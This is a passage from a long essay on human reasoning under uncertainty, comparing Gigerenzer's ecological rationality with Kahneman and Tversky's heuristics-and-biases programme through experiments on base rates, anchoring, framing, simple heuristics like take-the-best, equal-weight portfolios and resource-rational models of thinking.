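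Most people still get this problem wrong when it is given in natural frequencies, which limits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's comparison of the mind to a pocket calculator. A calculator works with Arabic numerals and would produce garbage if someone entered binary ones, but that wouldn't show that it can't multiply. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring too much from one format. However, a calculator gets every sum right once it receives the right numerals.

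A rival explanation came out of the heuristics-and-biases tradition. According to the review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, its supporters think that counts help only because they show how one group sits inside another, as the 8 women with cancer and a positive test sit inside the 10 with cancer. If so, anything else that shows the groups clearly should help too, and tree diagrams do. In the study of trees, adding a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 6 to 22 per cent with probabilities, and from 42 to 60 per cent with natural frequencies. But plain text with counts still beat a diagram with probabilities, so the diagram doesn't provide all the benefit of counts.

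### The exchange of 1996

Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), arguing mainly that people also make large, systematic errors about frequencies. One of their examples was a study in which people expected more seven-letter words to end in "ing" than to have N in sixth place. The participants were asked for a count, but their answers still broke the conjunction rule, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has N in sixth place.

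Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that they themselves had discovered the effect of asking for counts. In 1983 they had asked people about an imaginary health survey of men. When asked for percentages, 65 per cent of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25 per cent made this mistake. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting makes the right answer obvious because people can see that one group includes the other.

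Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's philosophical position "normative agnosticism". They argued that ordinary people do apply the conjunction rule to single events, since nearly everyone would agree that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer replied that following a rule sometimes does not oblige people to follow it always. He also thought it odd to defend a norm by appealing to the public's intuitions when Kahneman and Tversky's programme rested on showing that those intuitions were wrong.

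He denied ever claiming that people always judge frequencies well, and cited his own models of when they don't. He also didn't accept that the word study contradicted him. Tversky and Kahneman had put its two questions either to different people or to the same people with other tasks in between (their own accounts differ), so no participant had looked at both answers side by side.

Gigerenzer's main complaint was that the theory's explanations seemed to fit opposite results. A psychologist can say that people who ignore base rates judged by resemblance, and that people who rely on base rates too much anchored on them and adjusted too little. Gigerenzer compared this to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleepy because of its sleep-inducing properties. He recalled Tversky telling the audience at Stanford in 1990 that he had no theory, only empirical generalisations,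 and so couldn't be refuted.

Gigerenzer's criticism that the explanations are vague is fair, and it applies to Simon's theory as well. But an error can be real even if its explanation is vague. Kahneman and Tversky were defending the existence of the errors, and Gigerenzer was attacking the explanation of their causes, so both sides could be right, and largely were.

Kahneman and Tversky counted 12 biases in the 1974 article that founded their programme, 2 of which concerned the probability of single events. Gigerenzer counted 13, 5 of which included some single-event examples. By either count, most of the errors in the article don't depend on asking about a single event. The economist Sanjit Dhami and his co-authors point out that frequency formats help with some biases and leave many others unchanged. The hospital problem already asks about a number of days in a year, and most people get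 it wrong. The question about African countries in the United Nations already asks for a percentage, and a number from the wheel of fortune still shifts people's estimates.

### An experiment that both sides designed

To test their disagreement, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer's collaborator, agreed in advance on a set of experiments about Linda, which the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran as arbiter. The three published the results as *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) and called the method adversarial collaboration.

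Hertwig claimed that people don't commit the conjunction error when they answer in counts, and that the word "and" had caused the errors Kahneman and Tversky still found. Someone who hears "bank tellers and feminists" may think of all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", and that group really is larger than the bank tellers alone. He proposed two phrases that rule this reading out, "bank tellers and are feminists" and "bank tellers who are feminists". Kahneman agreed that the error would disappear with "who are" but expected it to persist with "and are".

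The first result contradicted Hertwig's prediction. When the questions about bank tellers appeared among irrelevant items, asking for counts did not remove the error with any of the phrases, even "who are", which both men had expected to work. When Mellers took the irrelevant items away, the error disappeared with both of Hertwig's phrases, so Kahneman was wrong about "and are".

The two of them disagreed in the article about what these findings meant, but their results narrow the dispute. Neither counts nor a short list is enough alone. In 1983, 85 per cent of people still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman gave them only two statements and no counts. People stop making the mistake when they think in numbers of women, the phrase has only one meaning and the two groups are next to each other on the page, but these three conditions seldom occur together in daily life.

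### Drawing from an urn and learning by trial

Wording can also leave people unsure where the evidence came from. Kahneman and Tversky had made up the descriptions of engineers and lawyers that they presented as random draws. Gigerenzer doubted that the word "random" was enough to make people think of a random draw, because they are used to guessing professions as a game. In the television version, the producers choose the guest, so a panellist who started from how common each job is would do badly.

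In 1988 Gerd Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let participants draw each description blindly from an urn. Their estimates came closer to Bayes' rule than to complete neglect of the base rate. When the researchers merely told participants that the draw was random, they neglected the base rate again, though less than in Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 study. Results with the uninformative description of Dick also vary widely between studies. If people used the base rates fully, the estimates of the two groups, which were given different base rates, would differ by 40 percentage points. Kahneman and Tversky found no difference, while some replications found differences of up to 37 points.

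The urn result supports Gigerenzer's view that people in the original experiment didn't share its assumptions. It also fits Kahneman's view, because people who draw from a mixture of engineers and lawyers have the mixture in front of them and are more likely to think of it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that base-rate neglect isn't a fixed feature of how people judge probabilities.

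Learning case by case has a similar effect. Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower had people learn to diagnose diseases from symptoms over a series of patients. They wrote that the learners' use of base rates was consistent with information that is "not ignored, only underused". In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky nevertheless cited the study as showing that learners had "no regard for the base-rate frequencies". David Shanks repeated and extended the study and found no conclusive evidence that learners systematically neglected base rates.

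But practice doesn't always move people towards the norm. Gigerenzer notes that people judge differently when they experience a task than when they only read about it, which psychologists call the description-experience gap. Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev demonstrated it with simple gambles in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some participants read a description of the gambles, such as a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 32 points. Others saw only two buttons on a screen, which they could click as often as they liked before making a single real choice. Each click showed an outcome drawn from one of the gambles.

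Of those who read the description, 48 per cent took the gamble, compared with 20 per cent of those who clicked. The gamble pays 3.2 points on average, more than the other option, so most of those who clicked chose the option with the lower average. This was largely because they stopped early, typically after about 15 clicks in all. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the 32 points, and would then reasonably think that the button pays nothing.

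People who read descriptions of the gambles mostly gave small probabilities too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, but people who learned about them by sampling behaved as if small probabilities had too little. This finding limits the range of choices that prospect theory describes. It also weakens the case that experience cures errors, because a householder who has never seen a flood has learned about the risk by sampling and may give it too little weight.

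Teaching reduces the errors more reliably. Fenwick and colleagues report that people can learn to solve Bayesian problems, whether these are stated in natural frequencies or probabilities, and that they retain the skill. A minority solve the probability versions without help, and the reviewers' unpublished work suggests that people with mathematical training do well at them. One would expect the same of long division, so the error looks more like a missing skill than a permanent illusion.

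### When the wording is a message

The two versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem describe the same outcomes in different words, so Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational person would treat them alike. Gigerenzer, citing Craig McKenzie and others, argues that a speaker's choice of words is itself evidence, and that a listener who attends to it is inferring what the speaker left unsaid.

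In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie tested whether logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. They gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, had them pour half the water across, and then asked for "the half-empty cup" or "the half-full cup". Although both cups held the same amount, people asked for the half-empty cup tended to hand over the one that had started full. In ordinary speech, people use "half-empty" to describe what a cup held before as well as what it holds now. A patient who hears a surgeon describe an operation by its death rate may likewise conclude that the surgeon is worried about the operation.

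The certain option in the disease problem is worded incompletely, so readers can fill in the rest themselves. It is either "200 people will be saved", which leaves out the other 400, or "400 people will die", which leaves out the other 200. Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the usual reversal of preferences disappeared when the certain option stated both numbers. This suggests that the disease problem is weaker evidence of irrationality than Tversky and Kahneman thought.

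The defence doesn't explain every framing problem. In a 1981 study, most participants chose the worse combination of a gain and a loss. The descriptions were complete, so participants could not have inferred from the wording that this combination was better.

### A month's income for the right answer

Critics of the heuristics-and-biases experiments often object that the participants had no reason to try. "Judgment under Uncertainty" (1974) reported that payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect of a wheel of fortune's random number on participants' estimates, and Gigerenzer conceded in a 1991 review that warnings and money did little to reduce overconfidence. But the dollar or two paid in a laboratory may not be enough to make people think hard for ten minutes.

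Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* They recruited 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where the same budget could fund larger incentives. Some students received nothing for correct answers, some could earn an ordinary laboratory payment, and some could earn a hundred times as much, more than a month's income. The tasks covered base-rate neglect, anchoring, puzzles like the bat and ball, and contingent thinking, which means working out what would follow if something were true.

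With the highest stakes, students spent about 40 per cent longer on their answers. Their performance improved slightly on some tasks and not at all on others. It improved most on tasks where a quick first answer was misleading, such as the bat-and-ball problem. The money did not come close to removing the error on any of the tasks.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people err mainly to save effort, because the students made the extra effort and their answers improved little. A defender of Simon's account could reply that the problems were beyond the students' abilities, so more time couldn't help. That is plausible for Bayes' rule, which few people can work out for themselves in an exam, but much less so for the price of a ball. The result better fits Kahneman's prediction that extra effort wouldn't necessarily bring the right rule to mind. One limit of the experiment is that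 the students worked alone and had one attempt, whereas someone with a month's income at stake outside a laboratory can wait a day or ask a friend who knows statistics.

### Which errors survive?

Some of the errors are easier to remove than others. The conjunction error with Linda is the easiest, since a carefully worded question about counts can remove it completely. Base-rate neglect weakens with natural frequencies, urns and teaching, but most untrained people still miss the Bayesian answer, and the chance to earn a month's income hardly helps them. The reversal in the disease problem depends heavily on what the wording leaves out. Anchoring is the most persistent. The wheel-of-fortune question is unambiguous, and neither small nor very large payments have eliminated the effect.

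Gigerenzer's version of bounded rationality therefore correctly predicted that clearer questions would help, but was too optimistic about how much. Kahneman was right about high stakes. The evidence on practice is mixed. Teaching and quick, plentiful feedback improve people's judgments, but a handful of experiences can make them more confident in the wrong choice. An error that survives a clear question may still come from a rule that works well on the problems people usually face, and rewording a laboratory question cannot test whether it does.

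## When does a biased rule serve a person better than an unbiased one?

A rule that misleads people in a laboratory may still be worth using elsewhere, and researchers have given two main reasons. When a person has little evidence to learn from, a rule that ignores some of it can predict better than one that uses it all. When thinking takes time and effort, a rough answer can be worth more than a precise one that takes longer. If scarce evidence explains people's errors, more examples should reduce them, whereas if people err to save effort, higher stakes and more time should help.

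Statisticians use "bias" to mean an estimator's average error, whereas psychologists use it to mean a systematic departure from a norm. A bathroom scale that always reads half a kilo too high is biased in the statistical sense, yet most people would rather own it than an unbiased scale whose readings are right on average but vary by five kilos.

### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, rest their case for simple rules on a standard result in statistics. It divides the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

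total error = bias² + variance + noise.

A rule's bias is the difference between the truth and the rule's average prediction across all the samples of evidence it might have learned from. Variance measures how much its predictions differ from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no rule can predict.

Suppose a woman has found a new route to work and wants to predict how long tomorrow's drive will take. Trips on this route average 32 minutes, though she doesn't know that, and their standard deviation is 10 minutes. Her old route took 30 minutes. She can average the trips she has made so far, which is unbiased, or ignore them and guess 30, which is 2 minutes too low on average.

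| Rule | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 30 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 104 |
| Average of 4 trips | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Average of 25 trips | 0 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| Average of 100 trips | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

After four trips, she does better to guess 30 minutes than to rely on her own experience. The two rules are equally accurate at 25 trips, and after that her experience is the better guide. But if the new route really took 45 minutes, guessing 30 would add 225 to her squared error, and even a single trip would be a better guide. A biased rule is more accurate only when its squared bias is smaller than the variance it removes.

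Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same point with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of different degrees to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials, which can bend more often, matched the samples more closely, but a fairly simple one, of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A degree-2 curve predicted temperatures there better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern. The degree-10 curve had also fitted chance features of the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

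Bias and variance add up to the total error only when error is squared. When an answer is either right or wrong, as when someone guesses which of two cities is larger, bias and variance combine by multiplication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Variance still matters for such guesses, but the two parts can't be added as they are in the table.

### Take-the-best

In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published a simple rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They called it take-the-best. A person who uses it knows some cues, for example whether a city has a football team in the top division or is a state capital, and goes through three steps:

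1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that favours one of the two cities.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours.

The validity of a cue is the number of times it points to the right answer, divided by the number of times it points to any answer. For example, having a football team can be a cue that a city is the larger of two. If only one city has a team in four pairs, and that city is the larger one in three of them, the cue's validity is 3/4. Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither has, don't count.

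Gigerenzer (1997) gives the example of a person guessing whether Bremen or Heidelberg is larger. She has heard of both, so she turns to the football cue. Bremen has a team in the top division and Heidelberg doesn't, so she guesses Bremen and ignores the other cues, even if they all favour Heidelberg.

When someone has to say which of two cities is larger and has heard of only one, she can choose that one without looking up any cue. Partial ignorance is useful here because people hear more about large cities than about small ones. Suppose she recognises 42 of Germany's 83 largest cities. She is right 80 per cent of the time when she recognises only one of a pair and 60 per cent of the time when she recognises both. She recognises exactly one city in about half of all pairs and both in a quarter. In the remaining quarter she recognises neither and has to guess. She will be right about 68 per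 cent of the time. Someone who recognises all 83 cities but knows no more about each will be right only 60 per cent of the time.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on those 83 cities with nine cues. They simulated millions of people with different amounts of knowledge and compared the rule with five methods that combine all the cues. These included multiple regression, which weights each cue by how much it adds to the others, and tallying, which counts the cues in each city's favour and treats them all as equally important. Take-the-best used less than a third of the information on average, and none of the other methods was more accurate.

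### The contest with regression

One set of cities could be a lucky case. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein extended the contest to 20 data sets, on subjects that included school dropout rates, house prices and how long mammals sleep. They scored each method in two ways. In fitting, it had to reproduce answers it had already learned from. In prediction, it learned from one part of the data and answered questions about the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages, including those for "minimalist", a version of take-the-best that looks up the cues in random order:

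| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression best explained the data it had already seen, but its accuracy fell nine points when it had to predict new data, while take-the-best's fell four. That gave take-the-best a modest three-point lead in prediction, which surprised experienced decision theorists. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences of them to guess the result beforehand. They usually guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to win.

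In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues used the German cities to compare take-the-best with stronger, more elaborate methods, including a neural network. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods were trained on up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind when they were trained on more. Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the training cities, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

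That lead doesn't always hold. The cognitive scientists Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the house-price data from the 1999 contest, which cover 22 houses and ten cues such as living space and number of bedrooms. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both had learned from 20 pairs of houses, but worse after 100 pairs. Similarly, the driver in the example above should start trusting her own trips after 25 of them.

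Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational when it fits the environment in which a person uses it, an idea he took from Simon's image of the scissors. By this definition, take-the-best can be called rational or irrational only in a particular environment. Researchers have proved that it does well under certain conditions, such as when the cues fall off steeply in importance. If the cues have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the lesser cues together can never outweigh the best one, so adding up the weights gives the same answers as stopping at the first cue that decides the matter. Take-the-best also does better on average than a weighted sum when there are few cues relative to the number of things compared, and worse when there are many.

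Gigerenzer and Brighton show that such conditions don't guarantee success. They compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that takes account of the cues already checked when ranking each new one. In an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated and fell steeply in importance, take-the-best had no bias at all and still lost to the laborious version. It won in an environment where the cues overlapped heavily. In both cases the gap came almost entirely from variance, and bias hardly mattered, despite the article's subtitle, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences". When take-the-best wins, it does so because its predictions depend less on which examples a person happens to have seen.

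To benefit from a biased rule, a person has to know which environment she is in. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, admit that how people choose among their simple rules is an open question. The contests tested computer programs, so they don't show whether people use take-the-best at all. However, Todd and Gigerenzer cite several laboratory studies in which people relied on a single cue, and others in which experts used surprisingly few cues.

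### Dividing the money equally

The same problem arises in investment. In 1952 Harry Markowitz, an American economist, showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. His method requires the expected return and variance of every asset, and a measure of how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets that makes 350 numbers, and for 50 assets 1,325. Nobody knows these numbers, so an investor has to estimate them from past prices. The naive alternative, known as 1/N, is to divide the money equally among the N assets, which requires no estimates.

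DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 versions of the optimizing approach on seven sets of financial data. Several versions included corrections designed to reduce estimation error. None consistently beat 1/N on any of three measures, which covered risk-adjusted returns and the amount of trading required. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that an optimizer would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to overtake 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

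Their data stopped in 2004. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with six of the data sets updated to 2023, which added the financial crisis and the pandemic. They compared portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of returns. For American industries, the optimal portfolio chosen with hindsight had a ratio of 0.55. When the same method had to choose each month's portfolio from the previous ten years of data, the ratio fell to 0.06, compared with 0.22 for a portfolio split equally among the industries.

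Again no strategy beat equal shares on every data set and measure, though more strategies beat it on some of them than in 2009. A strategy that spreads risk equally, instead of money, had a significantly better Sharpe ratio on three of the six data sets, but its portfolios were close to equal shares. The portfolio with the lowest estimated variance did much better than equal shares on a set of 21 assets (0.30 against 0.19) and much worse on a set of 24 (−0.33 against 0.19). An investor who could tell in advance which kind of market she was in would benefit from optimizing. The assets in most of these data sets were themselves portfolios, so the tests are weaker evidence about someone dividing her savings equally among a few individual shares.

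### Using less of the evidence instead of ignoring it

Results like these seem to show that information can do harm, but Bayesians have long held that someone who gets relevant evidence for free and uses it correctly can expect to gain, or at least not to lose. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reconcile the two. They argue that regression does worse because it uses the evidence badly, relying on a small sample as if the person knew nothing beforehand.

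Their argument starts from a modified form of regression. Ordinary regression chooses the weights w₁, w₂, … that make the squared errors on the known cases as small as possible. The modified form minimizes

squared errors + θ × (w₁² + w₂² + …),

so that large weights carry a penalty. In Bayesian terms the penalty is a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, that the weights are probably close to zero. If θ is zero, the result is ordinary regression. As θ rises, the evidence counts for less and the weights shrink. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the person knows which way each cue points, for instance that a larger house sells for more. They then prove that, as the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights become equal in proportion to one another. A choice between two houses depends only on those proportions, so the person ends up counting the cues on each side,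 which is tallying.

A second model has a prior about the overlap between cues, such as the fact that houses with more bedrooms usually have more living space. When the prior is weak, the model is ordinary regression, which takes full account of the overlap. An infinitely strong prior makes the model ignore the overlap, and it then gives the same answers as take-the-best if the person follows the single strongest signal.

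Regression and the simple rules are therefore the two ends of one scale, and Parpart and colleagues tested the whole scale on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. In all 20, the best predictions came from between the two ends, whether the models were trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. The researchers also found that ordinary regression beat tallying when both were given the direction of each cue in advance. Tallying had done well earlier partly because regression got the directions wrong in small samples.

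The driver's best guess lies between 30 minutes and the average of her trips. After 25 trips, guessing either one gives a total squared error of 104. Guessing halfway between them reduces her bias to 1 minute and her variance to 1, so the total is 102. After four trips, ignoring her experience is better than trusting it completely, but giving it a little weight is better still.

This refutes the idea that ignoring information is good in itself. It doesn't show that a person could do better than take-the-best in practice, because she would have to know how strong to make the prior. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength by trying many and scoring each on test cases, which a person meeting a new problem can't do. They leave open whether the mind uses simple rules as a low-effort approximation to a prior of intermediate strength or can use such a prior directly. If it uses one directly,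 psychologists may have mistaken a subtler process for take-the-best, because the two often give the same answers.

The defence from scarce evidence also doesn't extend to problems that supply all the relevant information, such as Kahneman and Tversky's taxi problem. People are told the exact share of Blue cabs and the exact reliability of the witness. They have nothing to estimate, so ignoring the share of Blue cabs adds error without reducing variance. Gigerenzer makes a similar point about the Linda problem in his 1997 article. He argues that solving it requires no knowledge of the world, no search and not even a pocket calculator, and concludes that it has little to do with bounded rationality. Scarce evidence may explain why people use rules that ignore information, but it doesn't make their answers correct when the question supplies everything they need.

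### When thinking has a price

Anchoring needs a different defence, because people who start from an arbitrary number and stop too soon aren't protecting themselves from a small sample. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have supplied one under the name of resource rationality. A mental strategy is resource-rational if, among those a given mind can carry out, it has the highest value of

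expected benefit of the answer − cost of the thinking.

Economists who study optimization under constraints apply the same principle to the cost of information, as with the buyer who visits four car dealers, while Lieder and Griffiths apply it to the steps of thinking.

In their model of anchoring, a person starts from some number and improves it by a series of small adjustments. Each adjustment is a random change that the mind is more likely to keep if it makes the estimate more plausible. The expected error shrinks by a constant proportion at each step, so early adjustments reduce it far more than later ones.

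Suppose that the starting number is 100 units out, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and each takes time worth 2 units of error. After n steps the total cost is

100 × 0.8ⁿ + 2n.

The first step removes 20 units of error, far more than the 2 needed to justify the effort of a step. The eleventh removes 2.1, which is just enough. The twelfth would remove 1.7, so the person should stop after eleven, with an error of about 9 left. An observer who knew the right answer would see an estimate that had moved towards the truth and stopped short, which Tversky and Kahneman described as insufficient adjustment.

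The model makes predictions about what should happen when the costs change:

| Situation | Best number of steps | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 11 | 8.6 |
| Time costs twice as much | 8 | 16.8 |
| Errors cost twice as much | 14 | 4.4 |
| Errors cost a hundred times as much | 31 | 0.1 |

If a person knew that her estimate was 100 units off, she could correct it at once. Because she doesn't, she has to choose how many steps to take from experience with similar estimates. If her starting number is 200 units off instead of 100, eleven steps will leave twice the error, about 17. The model therefore reproduces the main finding about anchors, that a more extreme anchor pulls the answer further.

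Lieder and Griffiths, with Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman, published two tests of the model in 2018. The first showed that it could account for ten anchoring findings already made by other researchers. The second was an experiment with a new estimation task, which let them control what participants knew and vary the penalties for time and errors separately. In both versions of the experiment, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had produced the starting number themselves or received it from the researchers. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers set the penalties in advance.

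The Nairobi experiment by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the model. According to the last row of the table, students offered a hundred times the ordinary payment should have taken nearly three times as many steps, and the anchor should have had almost no effect. They worked only somewhat longer, and the anchoring remained. The two experiments' results may differ because of what participants knew. People who have learned about the quantity they are estimating can tell which way to adjust, but a student with little idea of the answer can't, so extra thought may not help her. The simple model leaves out that difficulty. It also takes the starting number as given, so it explains why people stop short of the truth but not why they start from the number on a wheel of fortune.

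The economist Christopher Sims introduced a related theory, rational inattention, in which people decide how much to learn before they choose, and learning takes attention in proportion to how much it reduces their uncertainty. Suppose that one of two phone tariffs is $10 cheaper and a shopper has no idea which. If she values the attention needed for a unit of information at $5, the theory implies that she should look just closely enough to pick the cheaper tariff 88 per cent of the time. If she values it at $10, the figure is 73 per cent. She still makes mistakes, but looking more closely would take attention worth more to her than the money it would save.

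### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

A critic can object that the theory explains too much. Suppose that someone stops after three steps, with half the original error left. Three steps is the best number if each step costs her between 10.2 and 12.8 units. Every stopping point is the best one at some cost, so a psychologist who chooses the cost after seeing the behaviour can call anybody rational. In their review *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues acknowledge a "lingering concern" that without clear constraints everything could count as optimal. Lieder and Griffiths's method is open to this objection because its last step is to revise the assumptions about the mind's limits when the predictions fail.

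The best reply is to fix the costs independently, as the 2018 experiment did. But its results also fit a weaker theory, that people try harder when errors are expensive and hurry when time is, which anyone would expect. To show that people make the best trade-off between accuracy and time, a researcher has to predict how much they will adjust, not just in which direction. The Nairobi students did try harder when the stakes rose, but by much less than the example above would predict.

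The second objection is that finding the best strategy may be harder than solving the original problem. To work out that eleven steps are best, a person needs to know the size of her initial error, how fast it shrinks and what her time is worth. Simon raised this regress against economists, and Bhui and colleagues agree that it is real. They conclude that such a strategy can only be approximately optimal, and that some part of the mind must settle how much to think without deliberating about it.

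Stopping near the best point may be good enough. In the anchoring example, the total cost is lowest after eleven steps, at 30.6. It is 32.8 after eight steps and 33.5 after fifteen, so anyone who stops within that range does at most a tenth worse than the best. The economists' reply to Simon, that people can arrive at good behaviour by habit without calculating it, therefore works here too, but it gives up some of the theory's precision. Stopping anywhere in a broad, satisfactory range is close to what Simon meant by satisficing.

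In *Inquiry under bounds*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a "Standard Picture" according to which rationality consists only of consistent beliefs and preferences. On this view, the same standards apply to toddlers, adults and toads, though their minds differ greatly. We accept that a person's body affects which physical actions are reasonable for her, and do not blame her for failing to jump a river that is too wide. Thorstad argues that how her mind is built should likewise affect which mental actions we can require of her.

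Thorstad judges the process of inquiry and not only the belief it produces. Someone who stops after eleven steps ends with a wrong number, but she may have conducted the inquiry exactly as she should. People also aren't at fault for omitting a process they can't carry out. Thorstad claims only that psychologists should sometimes blame the theory, and that people should rely on simple rules in many circumstances, not all.

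Judging people by how they reasoned works well for the anchoring example, but the verdict on other errors depends on the details. A student who has money at stake on the bat-and-ball puzzle and doesn't check the answer has probably reasoned badly. A sound process can also give an inaccurate result. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, both groups may have stopped thinking at a sensible point, but their estimates were so far apart that at least one group was badly wrong, which matters to anyone relying on those estimates.

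### Is it ever sensible to look for agreement?

Psychologists have applied the same kind of analysis to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier attempts to show that this bias is useful. One simulation found that a moderate confirmation bias can help groups decide well, depending on how scarce resources are. Others have suggested that sticking to one hypothesis saves effort. Brody and colleagues find these explanations limited, partly because people's bias doesn't always change with the rewards as it should.

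Their own analysis concerns the choice of evidence. Someone wants to know whether energy prices will rise or fall and can consult only one newspaper. The one that gives her the smallest chance of reaching the wrong conclusion may be one that shares her opinion. In an invented example, she is 80 per cent sure that prices will rise. The neutral paper is right 70 per cent of the time, whether prices rise or fall. The optimistic paper predicts a rise 95 per cent of the time when prices will rise, and 55 per cent of the time when they will fall.

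If the neutral paper predicts a fall, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence in a rise only to 63 per cent, so she would still bet on a rise. Reading it therefore can't change her decision, and her chance of error stays at 20 per cent. If the optimistic paper predicts a fall, her confidence drops to 31 per cent and she changes her mind. Reading the optimistic paper lowers her overall chance of error to 15 per cent.

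Brody and colleagues derive a more general result. They represent each hypothesis and each source of evidence by an angle, so that a source can be nearer to one hypothesis or the other. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, the best source is neutral. As the person grows surer of one of them, the best source moves steadily towards it. If p is her initial probability for one hypothesis and δ the angle between the two, her chance of error after consulting the best source is

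½ × (1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)cos²(δ/2))).

With the 45-degree angle in the example, someone who starts at even odds has a 31 per cent chance of error after one source, 24 per cent after two and 19 per cent after three. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so she needs to remember only the latest answer and how many sources she has consulted.

The result depends on the mathematics of quantum probability, in which two sources may have no joint probability distribution. Brody and colleagues don't establish that newspapers behave like this. Few people with a confirmation bias respond to unwelcome evidence as the person in their model does. If she is 80 per cent sure of something and the best source contradicts her, her confidence should fall to 16 per cent.

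Much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is the opposite habit, discounting evidence that conflicts with one's view. In the newspaper example, the optimistic paper helps the reader only on the 13 days in every hundred when it predicts a fall. If she dismisses those predictions, she keeps the 20 per cent chance of error she started with.

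## Are unusual choices about risk preferences or miscalculations?

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, the median student valued a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 at $14, although it pays $5 on average. A student who gave this price may enjoy long shots, in which case the gamble is worth $14 to her and she has made no error. Or she may have little idea how to turn 5 per cent and $100 into a price and have settled on a figure that seemed about right, which would be an error. Prospect theory's formulas fit her price equally well in both cases.

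Economists have recently tried to separate tastes from miscalculations by experiment. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, uses "preferences" for the ranking of options that reflects a person's welfare, and "mistakes" for choices that depart from it. He adds that a mistake may still be the best a person can do once the effort of thinking is taken into account. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, instead call a choice "improvable" if someone with the same information, who knew exactly what the person wanted and could calculate perfectly, would have chosen differently. A shopper who takes a slightly worse phone tariff to save an hour of comparisons has made an improvable choice, but not necessarily a mistake.

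### A pull towards the middle

Suppose that a person has only a rough sense of how much a probability should count, and that when she is unsure she leans towards 50 per cent, an obvious starting guess for a gamble with two outcomes. If she puts a weight of 0.8 on the true probability p and 0.2 on this default, she treats p as

0.8 × p + 0.2 × 0.5.

She therefore treats 5 per cent as 14 per cent and 95 per cent as 86 per cent. Assume also that she values every dollar equally and neither likes nor dislikes risk. She would then price four of the gambles from 1992 like this:

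| Gamble | Average result | Her price | Students' median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $14 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $86 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$14 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$86 | −$84 |

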